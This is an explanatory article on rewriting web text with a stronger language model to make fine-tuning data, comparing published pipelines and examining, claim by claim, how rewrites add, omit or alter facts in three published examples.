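# Rewriting web-sourced responses with a stronger model before fine-tuning: what is gained in quality and what is lost in factual fidelity

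## What is being rewritten, and why not use the web text as it is?

Rewriting web-sourced responses is a way to make training data for chat models. A developer takes a passage from a web page, has a language model invent a question that the passage could answer, and then has a capable chat model rewrite the passage to read like a proper answer. The question and the rewritten answer make one training example. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) described this procedure in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* and reported that it produced better chat models. They also warned that both the web text and the rewriting could make the trained model less factual, and left checking this to future work.

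### Where training responses come from

A chat model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. According to *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026), the model gains the vast majority of its knowledge at this stage. But a pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many web pages that contain questions do the same. Fine-tuning makes the model something one can talk to by training it further on a far smaller set of pairs, each with an instruction (a question or request) and a response. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) scored their model during training only on the words of the response. The model therefore learns to produce whatever the response contains, including any errors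 and advertising slogans.

Responses written by people make good data, but writing them is slow and expensive and sometimes takes an expert, so the collections stay small. The LIMA models, a common baseline in 2023, learned from 1,000 hand-picked examples.

Another model can also write the responses, which researchers call distillation. This is cheap, and most of the datasets that Nguyen and colleagues compared with their own were made this way. But the trained model learns only from what the other model wrote. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the gains level off quickly, and Patel and colleagues cite the same work for the view that such training mostly teaches superficial imitation.

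Another source is existing web text, which covers more subjects than any team of annotators could. Until a few years ago, one could assume that people had written it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, ranging from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least central. Anyone who scrapes the web today therefore gets some distillation, whether they want it or not. Web text also still has an older weakness, which is that hardly any of it was written to answer a user's question.

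### Instruction backtranslation

Li and colleagues found a way to supply the missing question, using a method from machine translation. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) recounts that this method let translation researchers use text that existed only in the target language. A model translates the text back into the source language, and the resulting pair serves as training data. In Li and colleagues' version, the model starts from a web passage and reconstructs the instruction.

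The seed data were 3,200 human-written instruction-response pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Each pair was the first exchange of a conversation, and only English answers that human raters had put in the top rank were included. LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, was fine-tuned on these pairs in two directions. The backward model estimates p(x | y), which means it reads a response y and writes an instruction x that might have prompted it. The forward model answers instructions.

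The backward model then wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 web passages. Li and colleagues prompted the forward model to grade every pair from 1 to 5 as an example of how an AI assistant should respond, fine-tuned it on the best pairs, and had the fine-tuned model grade all the pairs again. They kept only the 41,821 pairs that scored 4.5 or more, about one in twelve.

The grading was essential. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ungraded pairs, adding more did not improve the model. With the graded pairs plus the seed data, their 65-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 83.7%, compared with 62.7% for the LIMA model of the same size. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to that of a fixed reference model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. These models are long out of date, but the method is still used.

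The grader was often wrong, though. On 250 pairs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, only 52% of the pairs it selected in the second round were high quality, and it found 44% of the high-quality pairs. GPT-4 scored 88% and 92% on the same test. The grading scale also omits factual accuracy. A pair scores low for navigation text, promotion, a blogger's personal voice or missing content, and high for being well written, focused and expert in tone.

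### What is wrong with the page as it stands

The 502,133 passages came from ClueWeb22, a research corpus of 10 billion web pages. Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (2022) drew it from a commercial search engine's index, favouring pages that searchers were likely to click on and be satisfied with, so the text was already better than the web's average. Li and colleagues then parsed the raw HTML with their own rules. They split pages into segments that each followed a heading and kept those between 600 and 3,000 characters. They discarded segments with repetitive sentences, headings all in capitals, or headings containing phrases like "quick link" and "free newsletter".

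Nguyen and colleagues object that this limits the supply, because someone has to pay for a corpus of popular pages and write the parsing rules. The complaint about payment is a little strong, since the licence is free and Overwijk and colleagues charge only a modest fee for shipping the disks. But ClueWeb's text doesn't seem much better than the alternatives. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 3,200 filtered pairs from each of several corpora, the win rate was 68.0% with ClueWeb, 67.9% with the best part of Dolma, a free and open corpus, and 66.8% with C4, an older one. With 805 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the differences are too small to show which corpus is better. Quantity and convenience are better reasons for leaving ClueWeb.

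Dolma's documents are plain text with the HTML already removed. This saves work, but the text has lost its layout and often still contains clutter. *AICC* (2025), a project on extracting text for pretraining, lists navigation menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers among the things an extractor has to separate from a page's main content. Fixed rules do this badly. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which also deals with pretraining data, used a language model to judge the pages that common filtering rules discard. The model rated 31% to 65% of them worth keeping, depending on the rule. Most such rules can only keep or drop a whole page, so a page with one noisy paragraph is either discarded or kept with the noise.

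One of the Dolma documents that Nguyen and colleagues print shows the irrelevant text that can remain in a web-sourced response. The question invented for it is when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether it made any recordings there. The document opens with a notice that the reader is browsing a tag archive for the pianist András Schiff, followed by congratulations to the conductor Bernard Haitink on an award and an announcement of his next concerts in Chicago. It covers the November 1990 tour and the two recordings only after that. The document answers the question, but a model that learned to respond this way would put unrelated material before its answers.

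Sometimes the question and the text fit each other poorly, and editing the text would not help. In an example from Li and colleagues, a company called Inclusive Sports Coaching describes its one-to-one programmes. The backward model turned this passage into a request from the company's owner, who wants to know what to put in materials for parents. The owner could hand out the text, but as advice it only repeats what his company already says about itself. *HSS-Synth* (2026), which still uses backtranslation, checks for such mismatches by having a model answer the invented question from scratch and keeping the pair only if that answer agrees with the original text on the main points.

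In Nguyen and colleagues' data, 13.6% of the pairs made from Dolma scored a 5. One can throw the rest away, or one can try to repair the text, and the repair is what the rewriter is for. (In a variant from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), the model drafts its own answer first and then corrects it with the help of the page.)

### Faithful to the page, or true

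A rewrite is faithful if it agrees with its source text, whether or not the source is true, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. If a web page contains the sentence "Spiders, like all insects, have six legs," a rewrite that repeats the claim is faithful but factually inaccurate.

- Rewrite A, "Spiders have six legs", is faithful and false.
- Rewrite B, "Spiders have eight legs", is unfaithful and true.

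People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, which causes confusion. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, counts rewrites like B as hallucinations even though they are true. *HalluLens* (2025) also defines the word in relation to the model's sources and argues for treating factuality separately.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two tests for answers to quiz-like questions. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. It fails the factual test if any claim contradicts the reference text, or is specific, checkable and untrue. The tests disagree when an answer adds something true that is missing from the reference text. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, and the verdicts of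 most judge models they tried matched these labels more closely when the models were asked about correctness instead of support. A reported hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the judge was asked to apply.

Their factual test assumes that R is correct. This is reasonable when R is the answer key of a quiz, but much less so when R is a web page, because a rewrite that contradicts the page may be correcting it, as in the spider example. For rewritten web text, it seems better to drop this assumption and check the rewrite only against the facts.

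How much the distinction between unfaithful and false matters in practice depends on how often a rewriter's additions are true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check machine-generated one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and found that over 90% of the material with no basis in the article was wrong. Current models have far more factual knowledge, so the share of true additions has presumably risen, but we would need to measure it to know by how much.

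### Additions, omissions, alterations

A rewrite can depart from its source in three ways. An unsupported addition is a claim with no basis in the source. An omission is a source claim that the rewrite leaves out. An alteration is a source claim that the rewrite changes, for example by giving a different number, dropping a "not", or expressing more certainty. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) calls these insertion, deletion and substitution, and illustrates them with toy sentences. In the insertion example, a trip last week becomes a trip to Alaska last week. In the deletion example, "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it." In the substitution example, a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes a shelter with 200 of each.

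The faithfulness test above checks only the claims in the rewrite, so it detects additions and alterations but not omissions. A rewrite that dropped nine tenths of the page would pass. Finding omissions requires going through the source and checking what the rewrite kept.

Some omissions are harmless, such as leaving out a tag archive, but the harmful ones are often small. Devaraj and colleagues describe a licence that lets people add cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words and so permits something the original implicitly forbids. Substitutions seem to be the hardest errors to agree on. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their annotators reached 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions, though the last figure may be low partly because substitutions were rare.

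### How strong a rewriter, and how close a copy

A "stronger" rewriter can be larger than the model to be trained, better aligned (trained more in answering like an assistant), or more knowledgeable. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-2-70B-chat to rewrite, and trained Llama-2 base models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The rewriter is stronger than the 7-billion model in all three senses, but it has the same size and pretraining as the 70-billion model, so its only advantage there is its chat training. Nguyen and colleagues also tried rewriting with the 7-billion chat model and with their own forward model, which was large but fine-tuned on only the 3,200 seed pairs. Both did worse, which suggests that a good rewriter needs both size and alignment.

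The model that cleans or rewrites the text does not always have to be large. ReScraper, the cleaning model of Yu and colleagues, has 0.6 billion parameters, yet models with up to 2.8 billion learn more from pretraining text it has cleaned than from text cleaned with the usual rules. However, ReScraper mostly deletes text, and it learned to do so from three teacher models, one of which has 27 billion parameters. For distilled responses, *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) concludes that a stronger model is not necessarily a better teacher.

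The rewriter's own knowledge probably matters most for factual accuracy, because a model that knows the subject can correct the page's mistakes but also has more material of its own to add. The obvious way to limit these additions is to make the rewriter copy from the page, which Nguyen and colleagues asked theirs to do where possible. Patel and colleagues, who make question-and-answer pairs for pretraining, require at least 80% of each answer to be text excerpted from the document. They allow slight rephrasing because most documents do not read like answers.

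Devaraj and colleagues found some evidence that factual errors are linked to how far a rewrite moves from its source. They studied news stories that professional editors had rewritten for easier reading, and scored how much each simplified sentence differed from the original, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely changed). The average was 0.34 for sentences that had lost nothing significant, 0.46 for those that had lost minor details, and 0.53 for those that had lost the main idea. Added information followed the same pattern. The editors were people simplifying text, so the correlation may not hold for a language model with a different task. Still, it suggests, as one would expect, that a rewrite that stays close to a web page is more likely to preserve what the page says, whether or not it is correct, but may read worse.

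## How does the rewriting step work?

In Nguyen and colleagues' pipeline, one model generates a question for a web document and another grades the pair before the rewriter revises the document to answer the question. The first two steps determine which documents reach the rewriter and which questions they must answer, so they also affect how much the rewriter has to change.

### From a Dolma document to a training example

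Nguyen and colleagues started with the part of Dolma that comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Dolma project had already removed duplicates and filtered the pages for quality and content. From what remained, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the text that a language model could predict most easily, a rough sign of ordinary, well-formed prose. They also left out documents that nearly filled Llama-2's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), which removed about a quarter of the Common Crawl part.

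The backward model, a Llama-2-70B fine-tuned on the seed pairs, then generated the question each document would most likely answer. The forward model graded each pair, and a small program extracted the grade from its reply, finding no valid grade in 12% of cases. Only the 13.6% of pairs graded 5 went to the rewriter. At that rate, the largest dataset of 51,200 pairs would have required about 376,000 documents. In a variant, Nguyen and colleagues skipped the grading and rewrote every pair, so the rewriter more often received a document that didn't properly answer its question.

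For each pair, Llama-2-70B-chat received the document, the question and a prompt, and wrote the new answer at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. These settings control how the next token (a word or part of a word) gets chosen. The model computes a score z_i for every token in its vocabulary, and the temperature T enters when the scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, the token probabilities are those the model learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draws one at random.

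This leaves some room for copying errors. Suppose the next word in the source is "1990", and the model gives it a probability of 0.85, with 0.06 for "1991". Top-p sampling keeps both because 0.85 alone falls short of the 0.9 cutoff, so the rewrite will contain the wrong year about one time in fifteen. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of "1990" would rise to at least 0.97, and top-p would remove every other option. Models presumably give the correct word a higher probability than 0.85 most of the time, but 51,200 rewrites averaging 468 tokens contain about 24 million sampled tokens.

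Before training, Nguyen and colleagues add a tag to each example. The 3,200 seed pairs, which they mix back in, get "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." The rewritten pairs get "Answer with knowledge from web search." They adopted this practice from Li and colleagues, whose web answers were raw text and looked quite different from the seed answers. After rewriting, both kinds read like an assistant's answers, so the tag mostly shows where the content came from. It's not very accurate, because the web search tag also covers anything the rewriter added from memory. At test time, Nguyen and colleagues tried the assistant tag and a combined one that allows for web search "if needed", and used whichever gave the higher win rate.

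### The prompt, clause by clause

The prompt contains a question and a "draft response", which the rewriter has to improve. It doesn't include the fact that the text comes from a web page, or any instruction to treat that page as the source of facts. Because the text is labeled a draft, a model with a lot of practice in helping people with their writing will probably treat it as something it is free to correct.

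Nguyen and colleagues then ask the model for a rewrite that is "as similar as possible", and to produce it by "copying text where possible". How much text the model should copy depends on how much the prompt's other requests allow.

The same sentence also requests a clearer flow and "a direct answer to the question". If the page contains the answer, the model can move it to the front, but otherwise it can't get one by copying. For example, a museum's page might list ticket prices and opening hours, while the invented question is whether the museum is worth visiting with small children. The model can leave the question open, infer something from the page (children get in free, so families are presumably welcome), or use what it knows about this museum or museums in general. Leaving the question open is the safest choice for faithfulness, but it most clearly fails to give a direct answer.

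The answer should also be "impeccably tailored" to the question, read as if an AI assistant had written it, and come "without extraneous information". This last requirement allows the rewriting model to omit parts of the page. What counts as extraneous depends on the question, which the backward model generated from the page, so a narrow question about a broad page makes most of the page extraneous. On average, the filtered responses only shrank from 499 to 468 tokens, but more may have been cut than this difference suggests, because rewriting can also add text.

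"Reflecting expert knowledge" is the most ambiguous phrase. It could mean that the model should bring out the expertise on the page or add its own. The request for an "engaging, and insightful answer" is ambiguous in the same way, because the model could meet it by adding insights that aren't on the page.

The prompt's only explicit limit on content is "Try not to add new facts", which appears near the end. A model could easily interpret "facts" as excluding praise, predictions and general remarks, and so add them. The prompt doesn't mention omissions or alterations, and a rewriter that changes "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" has arguably added no new fact. The prompt also gives no guidance on mistakes in the draft. If the draft repeats a web page's claim that spiders have six legs, correcting the number to eight adds a new fact, but leaving it at six hardly reflects expert knowledge.

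Finally, the model has to put its answer between two markers, so that a program can separate it from any surrounding comments.

When a page answers its question, the model can meet all of these requirements at once. It can copy the names, dates and quotations, put the sentence with the answer first, delete anything off topic, and add a few connecting words. It can even be insightful using only the page, for example by calculating from two figures that a cost has risen by half.

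When a page doesn't answer its question, the model can't meet every request, and it doesn't have the option of returning nothing. It seems most likely to exceed the limit on new facts, because both requests to stay close to the page are hedged ("where possible", "try"), while the requests for roughly ten qualities in the answer are not. Nguyen and colleagues don't seem to expect pure editing either. They suggest that "structuring and enriching" the web text may take a model that has significant knowledge itself. A rewriter that uses this knowledge to enrich a text will presumably add facts sometimes.

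### From copying to answering afresh

Other developers give the model more freedom than this, or less. Suppose a page reads "Posted by admin. The bridge, which opened in 1974, carries about 43,000 vehicles a day", and the question is how busy the bridge is. The possible treatments, from least to most free, might give these answers:

| Treatment | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Copying excerpts | "carries about 43,000 vehicles a day" |
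| Deletion only | The bridge carries about 43,000 vehicles a day. |
| Light rewriting | About 43,000 vehicles cross the bridge every day. |
| Reformatting | Daily traffic: about 43,000 vehicles. Opened: 1974. |
| Completing explanations | About 43,000 vehicles a day, or roughly one every two seconds. |
| Answering afresh | It is one of the busiest bridges in the region, especially at rush hour. |

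Patel and colleagues, who make pretraining data, come closest to pure copying. When their model wants to include a long passage in its answer, it writes only the first and last few words inside a pair of tags, and a program fills in the rest from the document. They did this to save computation, but it also stops the model from misquoting the middle of the passage. Their questions come from about 18 million templates based on real user queries, with blanks that the model fills from the document. Llama-3.3 70B produced the first 100,000 or so examples. Patel and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do the same job and used it to make over a billion pairs. In about 5% of its training examples, the correct output was empty because the template didn't suit the document. They kept only the pairs that a separate judge model graded at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

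Copying also preserves a page's faults. In one example, a contributor to a mailing list for diabetics, arguing about flossing, tells another that diabetes often comes with gum disease and a dry mouth. The finished answer to "what effects does diabetes have?" takes nearly every word from the page, including the contributor's misspelling of "xerostomia". It doesn't mention who wrote the remark and presents it as a general statement about diabetes.

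An editor that could only delete text would have much the same strengths and weaknesses. ReScraper, the cleaning model of Yu and colleagues, is close to this, but it is also used for pretraining. For fine-tuning, the closest example is the "wrapper" in *DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a model trained to turn a document into a question and an answer in one step. To make most of its training examples, Chen and colleagues took about 3,000 existing question-answer pairs and had GPT-4 blend each into a continuous text, adding or changing material where needed. The wrapper then learned to recover the original pair from the text, so it must have mostly practised finding the useful parts and dropping the rest. Another 300 or so examples used real documents, with GPT-4 writing the pairs.

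Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the result came from the document D. For a text s, with t(·) standing for the set of different tokens in a text, they computed

σ(D, s) = |t(D) ∩ t(s)| / |t(s)|

They computed the share of distinct tokens that also appeared in the source document, once for the question and once for the answer, and discarded the pair if the lower share fell below a threshold. They kept pairs from 12,426 of the 20,000 documents. The answers involved very little rewriting. Their average share was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on where the documents came from, so only 2% to 6% of the distinct tokens in an answer were new. This was partly because three quarters of the pairs came from Wikipedia and WikiHow, which are tidier than most of the web.

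The overlap score detects long inventions well but small errors poorly. It ignores word order, so an answer that swaps two dates from the page scores as well as a correct one. Adding a single "not" barely changes the score. Like the faithfulness test, it also misses omissions, because the denominator counts only the answer's tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues ask for light rewriting but don't enforce it with a check like this. In *Kun*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a model revise Chinese web text in a similar way. They first tried grading the question and answer together, but this discarded good web text whenever the invented question was poor. So they graded only the question, then had a chat model refine the answer to fit it. The chat model was no stronger than the model they wanted to train, since both were the same Yi model with 6 billion parameters. The chat model had been trained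 to chat on 26,000 hand-annotated pairs.

Annotators then rated the answers in 3,000 of the finished pairs, judging 66% excellent, 24% acceptable and 10% failures. The share of excellent answers was 86% for one collection of web text and 43% for another, so source quality probably still mattered a good deal after the revision. The annotators judged only how well each answer met its instruction, not whether it agreed with the page.

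*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes ReAlign, a method that starts from existing instruction-response pairs instead of web pages. It covers 46 tasks, such as writing an email, each with a format written by hand. A model rewrites every response in the format for its task. For tasks that depend on knowledge, the model also receives search results, so the new response can contain facts that the old one lacked. One can check those facts against the search results, but there is no comparable source for checking what a rewriter adds from memory.

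Some web pages already contain questions with answers, so nobody has to invent the questions. For *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected such pages, mainly for mathematics and science. They trained a simple classifier on 100,000 exam problems and used it to search Common Crawl for similar material. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helped them select promising websites, which left 18 million documents. A language model then extracted roughly 5 million question-answer pairs, returning nothing for the about 70% of documents that had none. Mixtral and Qwen-72B refined the pairs, which brought the total to 10 million.

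The refining models removed unrelated text and fixed the formatting. They also tried to write the reasoning steps when a page gave only an answer.

Many of these new steps follow from the question, so they have support that an invented date would lack. They also have to end at the answer on the page, which gives some protection against errors, but not when that answer is wrong, since a model can write plausible steps towards a wrong answer too. In a small sample of refined pairs, Yue and colleagues found that most had improved and a few contained new errors.

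In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to complete and correct answers by imitating professional editors. They used Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 pairs written by GPT-3.5 rather than taken from the web. Seventeen language experts examined 6,000 of the pairs, found faults in 46.8%, and rewrote about 2,300. This and the other manual work on the pairs took 129 person-days, so Liu and colleagues wanted a model to do the rest. Their criteria for a good response include correctness and "richness", meaning that it should be diverse, informative and expanded, so an editor who follows them will add material. That's reasonable when the original is a model's own attempt, which has no special claim to be right, but it would be riskier with a web page whose details the editor can't verify.

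*Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the most freedom, with a method called WebR. For a third of the examples, a model guesses a request that the page would answer, and then answers it without looking at the page. It then gets the page, as "Provided Information", and is asked to make its answer better and "factually correct". This reverses the roles in Nguyen and colleagues' prompt, since the page is used to correct the model's own draft. Jiang and colleagues don't ask the model to copy or to avoid new facts, so anything in its first answer that the page doesn't contradict can stay. With GPT-4o-mini, they report that the first answers averaged 522 tokens and the improved ones 591, so revising with the page added material on balance.

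In the other two thirds of WebR's examples, the instruction contains the page and an invented request, such as to shorten it to 200 words under clear headings, and the response is the model's rewrite. Because the trained model is given the page during training, an unsupported addition in the rewrite mainly teaches it to add things to text that a user has supplied. In the pipelines that hide the page, it would instead learn the addition as if it were a fact about the world.

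### Current practice

Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 don't follow a common standard. WebR, which makes fine-tuning data, lets the model answer first and consult the page later. Patel and colleagues' 2026 pipeline, which makes pretraining data, instead requires mostly copied text. *HSS-Synth*, also from 2026, still relies on backtranslation. These three examples are too few to show what most developers do.

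Cost may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues estimate that making 100,000 examples with GPT-4o-mini cost $38.57, so there is little reason to save on generated text at the scale of fine-tuning. At the same price per example, the billion pairs of Patel and colleagues would cost almost $386,000, which makes having a program paste in the long passages attractive on cost alone. Patel and colleagues also cite two risks as reasons for staying close to the source: the model could hallucinate content, and training on synthetic text could amplify the generating model's biases and errors.

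## What does a rewrite change? Three published examples, claim by claim

Nguyen and colleagues print three of their examples in full. Each includes a web text, the question that the backward model wrote for it, and the response as rewritten by Llama-2-70B-chat. For comparison, each also includes a distilled response, which Llama-2-70B-chat wrote from the question alone. The examples concern Apple's purchase of the music app Shazam, the light rail system in San Jose, California, and a tour by the Chicago Symphony Orchestra.

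The grading model gave the Shazam pair a 5, the San Jose pair a 3 and the Chicago pair a 1. Since the cutoff was 5, only the Shazam pair could have entered the main dataset. The San Jose and Chicago rewrites show what the rewriter does with text that the filter would normally remove.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't count the changes in these texts. The counts below come from a new claim-by-claim reading, and another reader would split some sentences differently. A claim is a statement that can be checked separately, so "in Leningrad on November 22" contains two. A list of similar items counts as one claim, and so does a repeated claim. A quotation counts as one claim, that the named person said it. Guesses about causes count, but praise, hopes and navigation text don't. Presenting a rough figure or a personal impression as plain fact counts as an alteration.

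| Example | Filter score | Claims in the source | Supported | Altered | Omitted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazam | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| San Jose | 3 | about 35 | 12 | 3 | about 20 | 5 |
| Chicago | 1 | 23 | 19 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

### Apple and Shazam

The web text is a single 30-word sentence saying that Apple has completed its acquisition of Shazam, a popular and highly rated music app with hundreds of millions of users. The backward model turned this into a request for an Apple press release announcing the acquisition, and the rewriter produced one of about 440 words.

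Nearly all of the rewrite is new. In it, Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, is "delighted to welcome Shazam to the Apple family", and Rich Riley, whom the rewriter describes as chief executive of Shazam, is "incredibly excited to join forces with Apple". One paragraph describes how Shazam recognises songs by audio fingerprinting and has expanded into lyrics, recommendations and playlists. Another covers its early days in Apple's App Store.

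The sentence is the opening of a press release that Apple (2018) published on September 24. The real release has about 200 words, less than half as many as the rewrite. Apple quotes only one person, Oliver Schusser, the vice president of Apple Music. Apple also announces that the app will soon be free of advertising, which couldn't be inferred from the one sentence the rewriter had.

About five of the twelve additions roughly match something in the full release. Schusser recalls that Shazam was among the first apps available when the App Store launched, and had since become a favourite with music fans. In the rewrite, Shazam was one of the first apps featured there and "quickly became a fan favorite". This similarity suggests that Llama-2's pretraining data included the release or news stories about it. The distilled response is further evidence, because the model generated it without the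 page and it still includes Schusser's name and title and Apple's figure of over a billion downloads. If so, the rewriter reproduced roughly what Schusser had said from its pretraining data, dropped him as the speaker, and made up lines for Cook and Riley. By the definitions used here, the App Store history is a true but unsupported addition.

Inventing quotations may not be a mistake when the task is to write a press release, since people who write them for a living do it routinely. For *Constructing Press Releases*, Sleurs, Jacobs and Van Waes interviewed and observed a writer at a public relations company in Antwerp in 2001. He said he usually writes an executive's quotation himself, based on what he thinks the person would want, and then sends it to the client, who normally approves it. He was only one writer, but the paper also cites earlier research that describes such quotations in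 the same way. A human writer given the Shazam request would probably have drafted a quotation for Tim Cook too.

The response isn't bad as an example of how to draft a press release, but Cook and Riley never saw or approved the lines attributed to them, and it has no placeholder or note to show that they are made up. During training it would even carry the web search tag. The distilled response also has invented quotations, and a false date in December 2022, but it ends with a reminder that it is only one possible version and that the actual release could be different.

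The custom also covers only the quotations, which are two of the twelve additions. The other ten are job titles and background facts about Shazam, and a company that misstates its own product's features in a press release has made an ordinary mistake. It seems reasonable to call all twelve unfaithful but to worry more about the ten that a reader would take as information. The quotations are a problem mainly if the trained model learns to invent quotations from real people when nobody has asked for a draft.

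Most of this would not have happened if the backward model had generated a question about whether Apple had completed its purchase of Shazam, because the 30 words would have fully answered it.

### The San Jose light rail

The invented question here is "Why doesn't anybody ride the train in San Jose?" The web text is an article by Eric Jaffe of The Atlantic Cities, which Grist's *Happy 25th anniversary, Santa Clara County’s useless light rail* quotes at some length. Jaffe mostly lists the ways the system does badly and says much less about why.

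The rewriter kept several of his figures: fewer than 1% of the county's residents use the light rail, taxpayers cover 85% of the operating costs, and a planned extension to Los Gatos would cost $175 million. The rewriter cut the operating cost of $11.74 per passenger for a round trip and the fare evasion rate of 7.2%, the highest in the region, along with every comparison with other cities. In the article, Minneapolis, Houston, Newark and Phoenix all run less service than San Jose but carry more passengers. Sacramento runs about as much service as San Jose in a similarly sprawling region and carries nearly 40% more passengers.

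These cuts matter more because the rewriter also added five explanations of its own, all of which help to answer the "why" in the question. The most prominent is that ridership may be low because the system has limited coverage and "primarily serves the downtown area and nearby neighborhoods". Nothing in the article supports this, and one passage mentions expansion to Mountain View, South San Jose and East San Jose. *Light Rail Planning Gone Bad* (Gutiérrez, 2013) reports that the network had 42.2 miles of track and 62 stations, which is hard to reconcile with a system that mainly serves downtown.

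Still, the idea that the trains don't go where people need them has some support. A Grist writer who used to commute on the light rail blames San Jose's low density and describes the network as skeletal, "barely providing access to anything". Gutiérrez relays a newspaper report that planners ran lines along onion fields instead of existing dense corridors. So the rewriter's explanation may be partly right, even though its description of the network is wrong. The Sacramento comparison, one of the facts the rewriter removed, would have helped a reader judge the explanation, since that region has similar sprawl and similar service but far more riders.

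The explanations also become more certain as the response goes on. In the second paragraph, limited coverage "may be" one reason. By the conclusion, low ridership "can be attributed to" limited coverage, slow trains and the tech industry's failure to invest in public transport. The claim about the tech industry comes from a passage where Jaffe describes private buses that take employees living in San Francisco to the campuses of companies like Google and Apple. He says people see these buses as a better option than Caltrain, the commuter railway. He doesn't connect them with the low ridership of San Jose's light rail or mention what the companies invest in.

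The rewriter also accepted the question's exaggeration and wrote of "why nobody rides the train in San Jose". A better answer would have started by correcting it, since the system served 32,000 one-way commuters at the time, according to Gutiérrez. That is few for a system of its size.

The claim about slow trains comes from a paragraph in which someone remembers riding the light rail in 1990, finding it strangely slow downtown, and coming back years later to "the same, sad slowness". The speaker is probably not Jaffe. The Grist writer mentions that his article includes quotes from people who dislike the system, so the paragraph is likely one of those, and lost its quotation marks or indentation when the page was converted to plain text. The rewriter then removed the "I" and the memory, and stated as fact that the trains move slowly through the downtown area.

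The statement happens to be true. VTA's *Downtown San Jose Light Rail Realignment*, a project page by the transit agency, describes downtown as the slowest part of the system, with a maximum speed of 10 miles per hour. Dropping the attribution therefore introduced no error here. But the rewriter would presumably have done the same with a mistaken memory, and readers would have had no hint that the claim rested on one person's impression. The other changes are smaller. "About 200" new riders on the Los Gatos extension became 200, and a rail link that "would" duplicate Caltrain became one that "will".

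The rewrite also removed the clues to the article's date. The article doesn't state a year, but readers can infer 2012 because the light rail had just turned 25 and Sacramento's system "also opened" in 1987. The rewriter cut both details but kept the sentence about Berryessa station, where the light rail "will meet" the regional BART trains. According to VTA, Berryessa opened in 2020, four years before Nguyen and colleagues published their paper. A model trained on this response would learn about the station as a future event, with nothing in the text to show that the sentence dates from 2012. This doesn't count as an alteration in the table, because the wording of the sentence is faithful.

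The distilled response avoids such problems by containing almost no facts. It lists eight possible reasons, nearly all hedged with "may", including infrequent trains, fear of crime and a lack of Wi-Fi. Most would fit any large American city. The rewritten response has more identifiable errors, but it also gives much more information about San Jose.

### The Chicago Symphony Orchestra

The Chicago text, the one that opens with a tag archive notice, received the lowest filter score and produced the most faithful rewrite.

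The rewriter moved the tour to the front, where it is needed to answer the question. It correctly copied the place, date, producer, engineers and tape editor for both recordings, Bruckner's Eighth Symphony in Leningrad on November 22 and Mahler's Fifth in Vienna on November 30. It added no claims and omitted three. Of those three, only the claim that the Leningrad session was the London label's first in the Soviet Union concerns the recordings.

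The rewrite was less successful at removing what the question didn't ask for. It drops the archive notice but keeps the material about the conductor Bernard Haitink, including his award and his April 2016 concerts, and moves it to the end. The model seems to have given more weight to the prompt's instruction to stay close to the draft than to its instruction to drop extraneous information. The rewrite also still describes the award as "this year's" without specifying the year.

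The one alteration is in the first sentence. In the web text, Georg Solti leads the orchestra's first trip to "the Soviet Union and Hungary". The question that the backward model generated from this text was about the first tour of "Russia and Eastern Europe", and the rewriter used that wording. The new wording isn't clearly false, since the Soviet concerts were in Russia and many people would put Hungary in Eastern Europe, but it makes a broader claim. If the orchestra had played in Warsaw in the 1980s, the rewritten sentence would be wrong even though the original was true.

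This kind of drift is easy to miss because the response matches the question, and only a comparison with the source page reveals the change. The example also shows that a rewriter can pick up errors from an earlier step, since the backward model had already made the description less precise when it wrote the question. The exaggerated "nobody" in the San Jose example entered the response in the same way.

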